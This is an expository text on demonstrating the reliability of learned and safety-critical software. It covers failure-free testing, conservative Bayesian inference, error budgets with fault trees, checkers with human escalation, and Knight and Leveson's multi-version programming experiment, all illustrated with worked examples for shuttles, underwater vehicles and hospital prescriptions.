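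Suppose 90% of the components submitted for a test fail 1 time in 1,000 and the other 10% fail 1 time in 100,000. After 2,995 tests each, about 5% of the bad ones and 97% of the good ones will have no failures. The bad ones make up almost a third of the components that passed because so many more of them were submitted.

Bayesian inference takes into account what the assessor believed before testing, but it normally requires the assessor to say how likely every possible failure probability is. Few assessors could justify that much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the beliefs that the assessor can justify, and gives the lowest confidence compatible with them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes an example.

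An assessor wants to show that a protection system fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. The developers aimed for 1 in 100,000, and the evidence from development makes the assessor 75% confident that they achieved it. The assessor is not prepared to say more than this, so the remaining 25% of the probability could lie anywhere on failure rates above 1 in 100,000.

Infinitely many prior distributions fit that description. The method looks for the one that gives the least support to the claim after a failure-free run, which means making the run as unsurprising as possible for a bad system and as surprising as possible for a good one. It therefore puts the whole 75% at exactly 1 in 100,000, where a good system is most likely to fail a test. It puts the whole 25% just above 1 in 10,000, where a bad system is most likely to pass. Writing θ for the starting confidence, ε for the developers'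 target and b for the bound in the claim, Bayes' rule gives the lowest confidence after n failure-free tests:

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

After 10,000 tests the assessor's confidence in the claim has risen from 75% to 88%, and after about 20,500 it reaches 95%. The failure-free rule would have asked for almost 30,000. The saving comes entirely from the starting confidence, and an assessor with less of it has to test for longer:

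| Starting confidence that the developers met their target | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence in 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 75% | 20,500 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 10% | 57,100 |

The worst-case prior sets a lower limit on confidence. Any other prior that fits the stated beliefs gives at least as much confidence, so a critic who accepts those beliefs and the statistical model can't argue for a lower figure. No assessor would choose the worst-case prior to describe their real opinion, since it puts all of its weight on two conveniently placed points.

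But a critic can still challenge the starting beliefs. If the 75% came from a reviewer's general impression of a competent team, the calculated confidence depends on that impression as well as on the test results. An assurance case therefore needs a separate branch of argument and evidence for the starting confidence, and its conclusion is no stronger than that branch. The table at least shows how much the conclusion depends on the starting confidence.

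### When the tests are not independent

The calculation so far has assumed that each test result is independent of the one before. Salako and Zhao examined what happens when the assessor isn't sure of that. Their model has two unknowns: x, the overall failure probability, and λ, the probability that a failure is immediately followed by another. If λ equals x, the results are independent. If λ is larger than x, both failures and successes come in clusters.

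In the extreme case, λ = 1, every result repeats the first, so further tests add no information. A system with a failure probability just above 1 in 10,000 would then pass any number of tests with probability about 0.9999, the same as its probability of passing one.

An assessor doesn't need to believe in this extreme case for it to cause trouble. It is enough that the assessor gives some weight to the possibility of clustering and can't say how strong it might be. Suppose the assessor in the previous example has a 5% suspicion that results cluster. Conservative inference assigns that 5% to the worst possibility, a system just outside the bound with perfectly clustered results. The lowest justifiable confidence then behaves very differently:

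| Failure-free tests | Confidence if certainly independent | Confidence with a 5% suspicion of clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 20,500 | 95% | 89% |
| 36,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 161,000 | over 99.9% | 75% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 9% |

The confidence peaks at about 90%, short of the 95% the assessor wanted, and then falls. After 161,000 perfect results, it is back at its starting value.

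This happens because the good system in the worst-case prior still fails once in 100,000 demands, so it would be quite unlikely to get through 500,000 without a failure, whereas the clustered system could easily do so. The longer the failure-free run continues, the more it looks as if the system could hardly have failed the test. Salako and Zhao suggest two ways this could happen in practice. The test cases might be unrepresentatively easy, or the oracle might be faulty, so that failures go undetected. A tester who sees 500,000 failure-free results from a system that should have failed a few times has good reason to check both.

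Salako and Zhao found the same effect in three imaginary assessors who had complete prior distributions for the failure probability rather than such sparse beliefs. These assessors began with between 60% and 83% confidence in the bound, and each assigned a 5% probability to clustering. At first their confidence rose almost exactly as it would have with independent tests, and the match lasted longer for assessors who began more confident. Their confidence then peaked and declined. Salako and Zhao prove that it must eventually fall to zero whenever the assessor allows any possibility of clustering.

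The opposite suspicion, that failures and successes alternate more than chance would predict, does almost no harm. This may happen if testers deliberately mix hard cases among easy ones, but a failure-free run is evidence against it, so the doubt disappears as the run gets longer.

The decline also disappears if the system might be perfect. A nuclear protection system can be simple enough for an assessor to believe that it contains no faults. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who is 70% confident of this. A perfect system would pass every test, so confidence keeps rising as successes accumulate. It levels off below certainty, however, because the tests can't distinguish a perfect system from one whose results are perfectly clustered. With a 5% suspicion of clustering, the limit is about 93%. Only some other kind of evidence, such as an inspection of the test procedure, could raise confidence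 further.

This kind of belief is hard to justify for a complex learned component. Salako and Zhao say that nobody can expect an automated vehicle's software to be fault-free, so they give it a small minimum failure probability. They find that a system with a few failures can eventually justify more confidence than one with none. A failure followed by a success rules out perfectly clustered results, the possibility most damaging to confidence, and after enough further successes confidence can approach 100%. However, each failure greatly increases the testing required, and consecutive failures increase it even more.

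In an assurance case, a suspicion of clustering is a defeater that more of the same tests can't remove. The case needs direct evidence against it, such as evidence that the test cases include enough difficult ones, or that the oracle catches known failures planted to check it. As the suspicion shrinks towards zero, the lowest justifiable confidence approaches the figure for independent tests.

### Records that omit the type of failure

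Operational records often show that a component failed but not how. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines what an assessor loses by working from such records. Its example is a safety monitor that checks each manoeuvre an automated vehicle plans and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a missed danger).

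They compared an assessor who knows only the number of failures with one who also knows the type of each. Both begin 90% confident that the monitor meets a target of about one failure of either type in 9 billion decisions. Both want 95% confidence in a claimed bound on its total failure probability.

The two assessors need the same number of decisions until the monitor fails, because before then there are no failures whose type could matter. After the first failure, their requirements differ. In one case, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. To return to 95% confidence, the assessor who ignores the type of failure needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions, while the assessor who takes it into account needs about 10 trillion, a thousand times as many.

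To see why, suppose the failure was a missed danger. An assessor who ignores the type of failure can treat it as an ordinary one, which a good monitor would produce at its usual low rate. An assessor who considers the type must allow that a good monitor's few failures might be almost all false alarms. Such a monitor would be extremely unlikely to miss a danger, so a miss is strong evidence that the monitor isn't good.

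How unlikely depends on what the assessor can justify. In the case above, both assessors believed that each type of failure had a probability of at least one in a million billion per decision. Without a minimum for each type, the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor never misses a danger. A single miss then reduces the lowest justifiable confidence to zero, and no further success can restore it.

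The factor of a thousand applies to an extreme case, where the assessor claims a bound barely weaker than the developers' target. With a wider margin, the increase is much smaller. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident in a target of 1 in 100,000, wants 95% confidence in 1 in 10,000, and can justify a minimum of one in a billion for each type. Under Salako and Muhammad's formulas, the assessor then needs about 8,300 decisions if there are no failures. With one failure, the assessor needs about 116,000 in total if they ignore its type and 136,000 if they take it into account. Most of the extra testing is due to the failure itself rather than its type. The collapse to zero is more worrying, because it occurs at any margin if the assessor can't justify the two minimums.

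Their result also shows a limit of conservative inference. The method guarantees the lowest confidence only for a given body of evidence and statistical model. An assessor who leaves out part of the evidence may therefore get a higher figure than the full evidence would allow, and still believe it is cautious. If the failure types are unknown, the assessor can calculate the bound for every possible combination and report the lowest. With two failures, the combinations are two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each. It is usually better to record the type of each failure, which the developer has to arrange before the vehicles go into service.

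### A stable system, a known profile and a trustworthy verdict

All of these calculations assume a fixed failure probability, which holds only while the system and its use stay the same. Salako and Muhammad say their results apply only between significant software updates or changes of environment. Other researchers have extended the method so that evidence about an old version can support claims about a new one, provided the assessor can justify some confidence that the new one is no worse. That a retrained component is no worse than its predecessor is a substantial claim. The longer a test has to run, the more likely the developer is to want to change the software before it ends.

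The tests also have to match the operational profile, because an overall result can hide how little the testers know about rare conditions. If the sun is low on 1% of approaches, a run of 2,995 tests includes about 30 with a low sun. Thirty successes rule out only a failure probability above about 1 in 10 in low sun. After the same failure-free run, a bus that meets a low sun on 20% of its approaches could still misread about 1 light in 50. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for low sun specifically, the testers would need another 2,995 approaches with a low sun.

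Finally, the oracle has to judge each outcome correctly. If it misses a random 10% of failures, the testers can compensate by running about 3,330 tests instead of 2,995, but extra tests don't help with a kind of failure that it always misses.

Some outcomes are hard to judge even with a complete record. When the safety monitor makes the vehicle brake and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. To find out, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually by simulation, and the answer depends on how the simulation models the other drivers. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that their bounds rely on these judgments being correct.

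## Modelling studies: from a component's error rate to a claim about the system

A developer who cannot run enough tests to support a claim about a whole system can divide the claim into smaller ones that need less testing. This requires a model of how a component's errors lead to harm. Engineers list the hazards, set a tolerable rate for each, trace its causes, and give each component a share of that rate as its error budget. They then test each component against its budget and argue that they have left nothing out.

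Engineers have long used such budgets for hardware, which fails at random as parts wear out. Software fails systematically, giving the same wrong output whenever it receives the same input in the same state. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, by Kläs, Jöckel, Adler and Reich, argues that a probability of failure still makes sense for a learned component. Some faults will almost certainly remain in it after development, and the inputs that trigger them arrive at random.

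### Listing hazards and tracing their causes

Dong and colleagues worked through the first steps for an unpiloted underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and wind-farm cables. They first listed what a successful mission requires, for example that the vehicle must not miss a key asset, hit anything or come too close to an asset it has recognised. They then carried out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry in which experts go through a system piece by piece with a list of guide words. For the data that pass from the object detector to the route planner, the guide words included "too late", "wrong value" and "no value". A misclassification could produce a wrong value, with consequences from erratic navigation to a collision. The experts also noted remedies, such as keeping the largest safe distance whenever the detector is uncertain. Adding a remedy can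 create new safety requirements, so the experts then have to repeat the study.

The next step is a fault tree, a diagram with the hazard at the top and component failures at the bottom, joined by logic gates. Below an OR gate, any one failure is enough to cause the event above, so small probabilities roughly add. Below an AND gate, all the failures must occur together, so the probabilities multiply, and each one must be the probability of that failure given that those before it in the product have happened.

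Engineers can work up the tree, from known failure rates to the rate of the hazard, or down it, from a tolerable hazard rate to a budget for each component. Many different sets of budgets give the same hazard rate. A better emergency brake, for instance, allows a worse camera. Dong and colleagues recommend that engineers try alternatives until they find a set that the components can realistically meet.

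### Where the tolerable rate comes from

The safety target at the top of the tree has to come from outside the tree. Besides the British and French criteria, Dong and colleagues mention minimum endogenous mortality, which requires that a new system not significantly raise the risk to the group of people with the lowest natural death rate. For many autonomous systems, they consider average human performance the most promising basis for comparison. Researchers have studied targets for self-driving cars that range from as safe as human drivers to a hundred times safer, using measures such as deaths per mile.

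This comparison requires records of how often people fail. Dong and colleagues wanted to compare their underwater vehicle with human divers and the operators of remotely controlled robots, but warned that the statistics might not exist. They set no numerical target for the vehicle and urged the industry to start collecting the data.

A justified target can also be too easy to meet. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a warning device for a small risk that people used to accept without a warning. Even a device that often fails to warn is better than none, so a lenient target would be defensible, but a developer could meet it without making cheap improvements. They therefore pair the numerical target with a separate argument that the developer has removed faults as far as reasonably practicable.

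### A worked error budget

Suppose a regulator tolerates one pedestrian collision per million approaches to a crossing. At that rate, a fleet of 100 shuttles that each pass 200 crossings a day would hit someone about every 50 days. A real regulator would be unlikely to accept this, but the round number keeps the arithmetic simple.

Someone is on the crossing in 1% of approaches. The camera component should detect them. If it doesn't, a laser scanner should trigger the emergency brake, but it fails to do so in 10% of these cases. A collision requires all of this to happen together, so the fault tree has a single AND gate, and the component's budget p follows from

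$$0.01 \times p \times 0.1 = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

The component may therefore miss the pedestrian on 1 in 1,000 approaches to an occupied crossing. By the failure-free rule, the testers need about 3,000 such approaches without a miss for 95% confidence. Testing the original claim directly would take about three million ordinary approaches, or 41 years for one shuttle. The testers could also take a middle course and test the whole shuttle, but only at occupied crossings:

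| What they test | Rate they have to rule out | Failure-free tests | What they have to show separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole shuttle, all approaches | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | – |
| Whole shuttle, occupied crossings | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | At most 1% of crossings are occupied, and collisions happen only there |
| Camera component, occupied crossings | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | The same, and the scanner fails for at most 10% of the people the camera misses |

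The first reduction, by a factor of 100, comes from leaving out the 99% of approaches where the crossing is empty. The testers have to be sure that nothing harmful happens on those approaches. If they counted a crossing as empty when a child was waiting behind a parked van and then ran out, their 30,000 tests would contain no such case, whereas three million ordinary approaches probably would. The 1% figure also has to be right for the shuttle's route. Near a school, the crossing might be occupied on 3% of approaches, and the same shuttle would then cause three collisions per million approaches.

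This reduction also depends on the testers being able to produce the situation on demand. If they waited for 3,000 occupied crossings in ordinary service, the shuttle would need to make 300,000 approaches. They can stage the encounters or search old recordings for them, but then they have to show that the people in those tests look and move like the people on the route.

The remaining factor of ten comes from the scanner, and depends on how often the scanner fails for people the camera has missed. Common causes can raise that rate well above the scanner's failure rate for pedestrians in general. There will be five collisions per million approaches if the scanner fails for half of the people the camera misses, and ten if road spray always blinds both sensors together. The results of the 3,000 camera tests would be the same in every case.

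Each of the three numbers is also uncertain. If the developer has 95% confidence in each, cautiously adding up the three 5% doubts leaves only 85% confidence in the result. To keep 95% overall, the developer needs about 98.3% confidence in each number, which raises the camera tests from 3,000 to about 4,100. That increase is small compared with the saving. Reaching 98.3% confidence in the scanner's failure rate is much harder, because the camera's real misses are so rare.

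### Getting more out of each labelled picture

Stricter error budgets soon require a lot of testing again. A component that may err only once in 100,000 situations needs about 300,000 tests, each with a known correct answer. Dong and colleagues developed a way to generate many of these tests from pictures that people have already labelled.

They start from the observation that pictures with different true labels always differ by some minimum amount. A picture that differs from a known stop sign by less than that minimum must also show a stop sign, so testers can make thousands of slightly altered copies and know the right answer for all of them. The copies are worth testing because learned classifiers often lack robustness, which means a change too small for a person to notice can change the classifier's answer.

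Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method's four steps on an artificial problem from Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier must label points in a square.

1. They divide the square into cells smaller than the minimum distance between points with different labels. The distance was 0.004013 on a square with sides of length 1, so they used 250 × 250 cells with sides of 0.004.
2. They estimate how often an input will fall in each cell by smoothing out the distribution of the points in the data set. This gives an approximate operational profile.
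3. They draw random points within each cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong. A labelled point in the cell supplies the right answer. If the cell has none, they accept the classifier's own most frequent answer as correct. If it contains points with conflicting labels, they count the classifier as always wrong there.
4. They add up the cells' error rates, weighting each by how often its inputs occur:

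$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

Here λ is again the overall misclassification probability, m is the number of cells, λᵢ is the error rate within cell i, and Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in that cell.

Pictures have too many pixels for anyone to divide the space of all pictures into cells, so Dong and colleagues use a second neural network to compress each picture to a handful of numbers, and estimate the operational profile from those. They then test altered copies of a random sample of the original pictures. They tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. For each collection, they trained one classifier in the ordinary way and another by adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from deliberately altered pictures.

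| Data | Error on the ordinary test set | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Second set of points | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Third set of points | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubled the ordinary test error but cut the estimated λ by more than two thirds, so the classifiers rank in opposite order on the two measures. Dong and colleagues attribute the gaps between the columns to how robust each classifier is and how uneven the operational profile is. They consider λ more informative than the test error.

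The lower estimates warrant caution. If the test set matches the operational profile and its labels are right, the ordinary test error is itself an estimate of λ, so the two columns should roughly agree. For the artificial points, the rule for cells without a labelled point could explain much of the gap. If the classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout such a cell, the method counts that answer as correct and records no errors. For pictures, the result depends on treating all small alterations as equally likely. Rain on a lens doesn't alter pixels in that way, so a classifier could do much better or worse in real weather than on the altered copies.

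The published margins are also too narrow given these doubts. For the Siemens points, Dong and colleagues give an estimate of 0.4891% and an upper bound of 0.4899% with 97.5% confidence. Their formula produces this bound only if the figure they list as a variance is a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound should be about 0.88%. Either way, the margin covers only the error from estimating the cells' rates and weights, which they assume are independent of each other. It leaves out any doubt about the labels or the shape of the profile within a cell.

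In another test, they applied the method to CORONET, a tool that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. The method's estimate agreed with one from 100,000 plain random samples. This supports the calculation, although CORONET takes only 11 inputs, far fewer than the thousands in a picture.

### The underwater and ground vehicles

Dong and colleagues tested the underwater vehicle's detector in simulation on six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the vehicle's docking cage. They collected the training pictures in one simulated pool and ran the missions in a smaller simulated tank, so that the detector could not rely on memorising its surroundings. Average precision measures how well a detector finds and names objects, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adversarial training lowered it from 0.92 to 0.85 on test pictures, but the estimated λ improved.

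The second vehicle was a real wheeled robot that had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training reduced average precision from 0.99 to 0.80, and for the one-way sign from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues conclude from the estimates of λ that the loss of ordinary accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness and make a detector less reliable overall. A developer therefore can't assume that a technique which reduced λ on one vehicle will reduce it on another.

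Neither study follows the whole chain. Dong and colleagues drew part of a fault tree for the underwater vehicle, with the loss of a safe distance at the top, but they had no tolerable rate from which to derive a budget for the detector. They plotted the vehicles' estimates of λ as curves but did not compare them with a required value. The estimates also cover only whether the detector labels an object correctly. It could still report the object in the wrong place or too late, or lose track of it, and each of those failures would need its own budget.

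### Use outside the tested scope, and wrong labels

An error budget also has to cover a component's use in untested conditions. Kläs and colleagues show how, using illustrative, assumed figures for a stop-sign detector on German public roads. They require 99.99% confidence that the detector overlooks a stop sign without giving a warning at most 2 times in 1,000. In a test with 100,000 pictures of stop signs, it would have to overlook fewer than 149.

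But the car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the intended scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the detector always fails there. If it fails with probability q within its scope and the chance of out-of-scope use is s, the overall failure probability is at most

$$q(1-s) + s$$

With s = 0.0005, the test has to show a failure rate of about 0.0015 instead of 0.002. Some safeguards can make up for part of this reduction. If a monitor flags 85 of about 200 failures in a test, the developer can claim with 99.99% confidence that it flags at least 30% of failures. A satellite-navigation check could recognise 99% of trips abroad, which in the example make up half of all out-of-scope use. Finally, Kläs and colleagues suppose that 1 in 1,000 test pictures has a wrong label and that every wrong label hides a real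 failure.

| Considerations included so far | Failure rate the test has to show |
|---|---|
| Tests within the scope only | 0.0020 |
| Out-of-scope use | 0.0015 |
| Monitor for the detector's failures | 0.0021 |
| Satellite-navigation check | 0.0025 |
| Wrong labels | 0.0015 |

Without the two safeguards, wrong labels would reduce the figure from 0.0015 to 0.0005. By the same calculation, the detector could then miss at most about 25 of the 100,000 stop signs. A developer who ignored both out-of-scope use and wrong labels would accept almost six times as many misses.

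The same allowances would be hard to fit within the shuttle camera's budget of 1 in 1,000. If 1 in 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian fell outside the tested scope, they would use up the whole budget even if the camera never failed within that scope. The developer would have to show that such encounters are much rarer, and Kläs and colleagues acknowledge that this usually takes expert judgement as well as statistics. They recommend software that detects unfamiliar inputs but advise against relying on it in the calculation, because nobody has a representative sample of such inputs to test it on. The satellite-navigation check is an exception, since fleet records show how often cars go abroad.

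AMLAS, a method that Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, covers more faults in test data than wrong labels. The developer uses the system's safety requirements to derive requirements for the learned component, and uses those to derive requirements for the data. Kläs and colleagues summarise the method as requiring data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the shuttle, relevant pictures would come from a camera mounted at the same height as its own. A complete set would include wheelchair users and people with umbrellas, accurate labels would mark everyone on the crossing, and a balanced set would contain enough night pictures for the testers to measure performance at night.

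AMLAS requires the developer to justify and document any shortfall in the data. Kläs and colleagues also want to subtract its effect from the error budget, but so far they have worked out how to do this only for wrong labels. A developer who discovers that the test set contains no umbrellas can follow AMLAS and record the gap, but has no formula for how the gap affects the failure rate.

### One estimate for each situation

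Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep a separate estimate for every combination of conditions, such as "rain, night". For each combination they count the component's successes r and failures f, and calculate

$$u = \frac{2}{r+f+2}, \qquad E = \frac{r}{r+f+2} + a\,u$$

where E is the estimated chance of success and u measures how little evidence there is. The starting assumption a, normally 0.5, dominates when there are few observations and hardly matters when there are many. A single truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed, gives E = 0.33 and u = 0.67, whereas the plain success rate would be zero. If the system isn't sure which situation it is in, it divides the observation between the candidates. With an 80% chance of rain, for example, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of one in dry weather.

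The developer can keep updating these estimates after release by running the component in shadow mode, in which it processes real inputs but has no influence on the vehicle. Herd and colleagues tried the calculation on 10,000 labelled street pictures, using a detector that looked for people, among other things:

| Situation | People found | People missed | E | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.65 | 0.0001 |
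| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.65 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.58 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.25 | 0.083 |

The overall figure of 65% barely reflects the collapse in the detector's success rate in fog at dawn or dusk, because only 22 of the 24,650 people appeared in those conditions. Herd and colleagues treat this mainly as a situation that needs more data. But if the 22 observations are independent, they are already enough to put the success rate in those conditions below about 45%. Their independence is doubtful, since the pictures contain about 2.5 people each on average and several of the 22 may have stood side by side in the same fog.

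When Herd and colleagues recombined the situations, they got the same overall success rate of 65%, because they had taken the frequency of each situation from the same pictures. The uncertainty was 21 times as large because it now included doubt about rare situations and how often they occur. The method is more useful when the developer enters how often each situation occurs on a different route. On a harbour road where a fifth of approaches are in fog at dawn or dusk and the rest are on clear days, the same detector would find only about 57% of people.

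None of these figures can go directly into the shuttle's fault tree. A miss rate of one in three people cannot be compared directly with a budget of 1 in 1,000, because it includes people who are far away or mostly hidden, and because a moving shuttle takes many pictures before it reaches a crossing. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that missing someone nearby matters more. For an error budget, the developer would have to count encounters with a person on the crossing, and count a miss only if the camera failed to detect the person in time for the shuttle to stop.

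Separate estimates also reduce the number of tests saved in the worked example, because supporting a claim of 1 in 1,000 for every situation takes about 3,000 tests in each. Each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of situations, so ten conditions give 1,024 situations and require about three million tests, as many as testing the whole shuttle directly.

The developer could allow a higher miss rate in rare situations. If fog at dawn or dusk accounts for 0.5% of encounters, a miss rate of 1 in 20 there would use only a quarter of the camera's overall budget, and 59 failure-free tests would be enough to support it. The average would stay within the target, but anyone who crossed in that fog would face 50 times the miss rate the overall budget allows. The regulator would have to decide whether this is acceptable, because the fault tree can't determine that. Herd and colleagues suggest restricting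 operation in conditions where the detector is weak, which for the shuttle would mean staying in the depot until the fog lifts.

### Arguing that nothing is missing

Herd and colleagues assume that their list of situations is complete, and every other step of the chain relies on a similar assumption. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) make such assumptions explicit as side claims in their safety-case templates for autonomous systems, written for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. One side claim is that a system that meets its requirements is safe enough. To support it, the developer has to show that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid.

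Dong and colleagues' argument template extends this structure down to the test data. It divides the system's numerical requirements among the components, with a side claim that the fault-tree analysis is sufficient. It then divides the object detector's claim into naming objects, locating them, detecting them in time and tracking them. The naming claim becomes a bound on λ with a stated confidence. The bound covers only safety-relevant errors, and only the picture in which an object first comes into view, so that successive inputs are roughly independent. Below this claim, the template has one branch for each of the four steps of the estimate, with each step's assumptions as side claims. Dong and colleagues leave several branches for others to fill in, including the sufficiency of the fault tree.

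A list of hazards is not evidence of its own completeness, so Bloomfield and colleagues recommend searching for defeaters, which they divide into reasons to believe that a claim is false and reasons only to doubt it. A record of a shuttle hitting someone ten metres beyond a crossing would show that the claim "collisions happen only at occupied crossings" is false. If nobody on the hazard team had driven the route, that would only be a reason to doubt the claim. They also suggest writing a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe, and they held two workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters in the group's templates. Answering each defeater adds claims and evidence to the assurance case.

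A developer can also reserve part of the tolerable rate for hazards that the search missed. If the shuttle's developer reserved half, the camera's budget would fall to 1 in 2,000 and the test would grow to about 6,000 encounters. The developer cannot calculate whether half is enough. The direct test could show this once there is a fleet, because 100 shuttles with safety drivers on board would make three million approaches in 150 days. However, the drivers would prevent some of the collisions that the test is supposed to count, and each intervention would be as hard to judge as the safety monitor's braking.

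## Experiments on error detection and escalation

In the shuttle's error budget, the camera can miss ten times as often if a laser scanner catches nine in ten of its misses. Many AI systems similarly use a checker to flag outputs that look wrong, and a person or a more careful process then handles the flagged cases. The checker can be a second sensor, an ordinary program or another AI model. Developers of frontier AI agents use this arrangement when they have one model monitor another's actions and pass suspicious ones to staff. To put such a safeguard into a fault tree, an assessor needs the residual error rate, which depends on how well the checker and the reviewer handle the errors the component actually makes.

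### What remains after checking

A safeguard removes an error only if the system checks that case, the checker flags it, and whoever receives the flag responds correctly and in time. The residual error rate is therefore

$$e_{\text{residual}} = e \times (1 - c \times d \times r)$$

where e is the component's own error rate, c is the share of cases that the system checks, d is the share of real errors that the checker flags (1 minus its miss rate), and r is the share of flagged errors that get a correct response in time.

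Suppose a hospital uses an AI component to transcribe a million prescriptions, and it gets 1,000 wrong. Of these errors, 800 are impossible doses, which are easy to spot, and 200 are plausible doses of a drug with a similar name, which are hard to spot. A second model checks every prescription and misses 5% of the easy errors and 60% of the hard ones. A pharmacist then corrects 80% of the errors the checker flags.

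| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by the component | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Missed by the checker | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| Flagged, but not corrected by the pharmacist | 152 | 16 | 168 |
| Left at the end | 192 | 136 | 328 |

With c = 1, d = 0.84 and r = 0.8 in the formula, the error rate falls from 1,000 to 328 per million. Hard errors rise from a fifth of all errors to about two fifths.

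The checker also flags 2% of the 999,000 correct prescriptions. This adds 19,980 false alarms to the 840 real ones, so only about 4% of the alerts are real. The formula has no term for false alarms, but they can cause errors of their own. If the pharmacist wrongly changes 1% of the correct prescriptions that the checker flags, that creates 200 new errors and brings the total to 528. If the pharmacist wrongly changes more than about 3.4% of them, the hospital would be better off without the checker.

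A better component makes the pharmacist's job harder. If the component made only 100 errors per million, with the same mix of easy and hard ones, the checker would flag 84 real errors among about 20,000 alerts. The pharmacist would see about 240 alerts for every real error, and few people stay attentive when almost all alerts are false.

A correct response can also come too late. A shuttle travelling at 25 km/h covers about 70 metres while a remote operator takes ten seconds to look at a picture. Unless the shuttle stops first, the operator's answer contributes nothing to r. Alerts may also arrive in bursts, for instance when fog rolls in. An average r measured on quiet days would then be too high for the operators' busiest hours.

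### Testing the checker on the wrong errors

Testers often measure a checker by planting errors and counting how many it flags. Planted errors tend to be obvious, because somebody had to think of them. If the hospital's testers planted only impossible doses, they would measure a miss rate of 5% and predict that 50 errors per million get past the checker, when the real number is 160. After the pharmacist's corrections, they would predict 240 errors and get 328, over a third more. Planting another 10,000 impossible doses would make the testers more confident in their estimate without correcting it.

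To measure the checker's miss rate accurately, testers need errors that the component really made, in realistic proportions, and these are scarce. The checker must catch all of 29 hard errors to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 10% of them. The component makes one hard error in every 5,000 prescriptions, so testers would have to go through about 145,000 prescriptions with known correct answers to collect 29.

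Records from daily use aren't enough to estimate the checker's miss rate, because they list only the errors it flagged. The hospital could ask pharmacists to re-examine a random sample of the prescriptions that passed, but only about 1 in 6,100 of those is wrong. A sample of 10,000 would contain one or two errors on average, which is far too few to estimate a miss rate.

The share of cases checked, c, can mislead in a similar way. If the hospital could check only half of its prescriptions and picked them at random, c would be 0.5 and 664 errors would remain. If it picked the riskier half, the checked prescriptions might contain 90% of the errors. The right value for c would then be 0.9, and the hospital would again need data on real errors to justify it.

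### Programs that fail together

A checker is least useful when it fails for the same reason as the component it checks. Multi-version programming, which takes a majority vote among separately written programs, relies on such shared failures being rare. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

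Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

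Each version was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If the versions had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of about 100, far above the 2.33 required.

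Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them too. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one. A majority vote on the complete output between these two and any third version would still fail on all 323 inputs, because two of the three votes would be wrong.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of these involved more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different result when a computer rounds the numbers. Several checked whether three points lie on a straight line but missed one of the two ways this can happen. The specification was clear on both issues. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead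 different people to make mistakes in the same place. Another possibility is that debugging and testing remove the simpler, individual mistakes and leave the shared ones.

The experiment used one small problem, and the longest version had only 1,004 lines. Most of the programmers had little professional experience, though one who had worked at two national laboratories also made several of the common mistakes. Knight and Leveson allow that a vote among several versions may still improve reliability, but by less than an assessor would calculate by multiplying the versions' failure rates.

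Cost used to limit the use of multi-version programming. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again now that language models can write the extra versions cheaply. A developer who gets all the versions from one model has less reason to expect different mistakes than Knight and Leveson had when 27 students each wrote a version.

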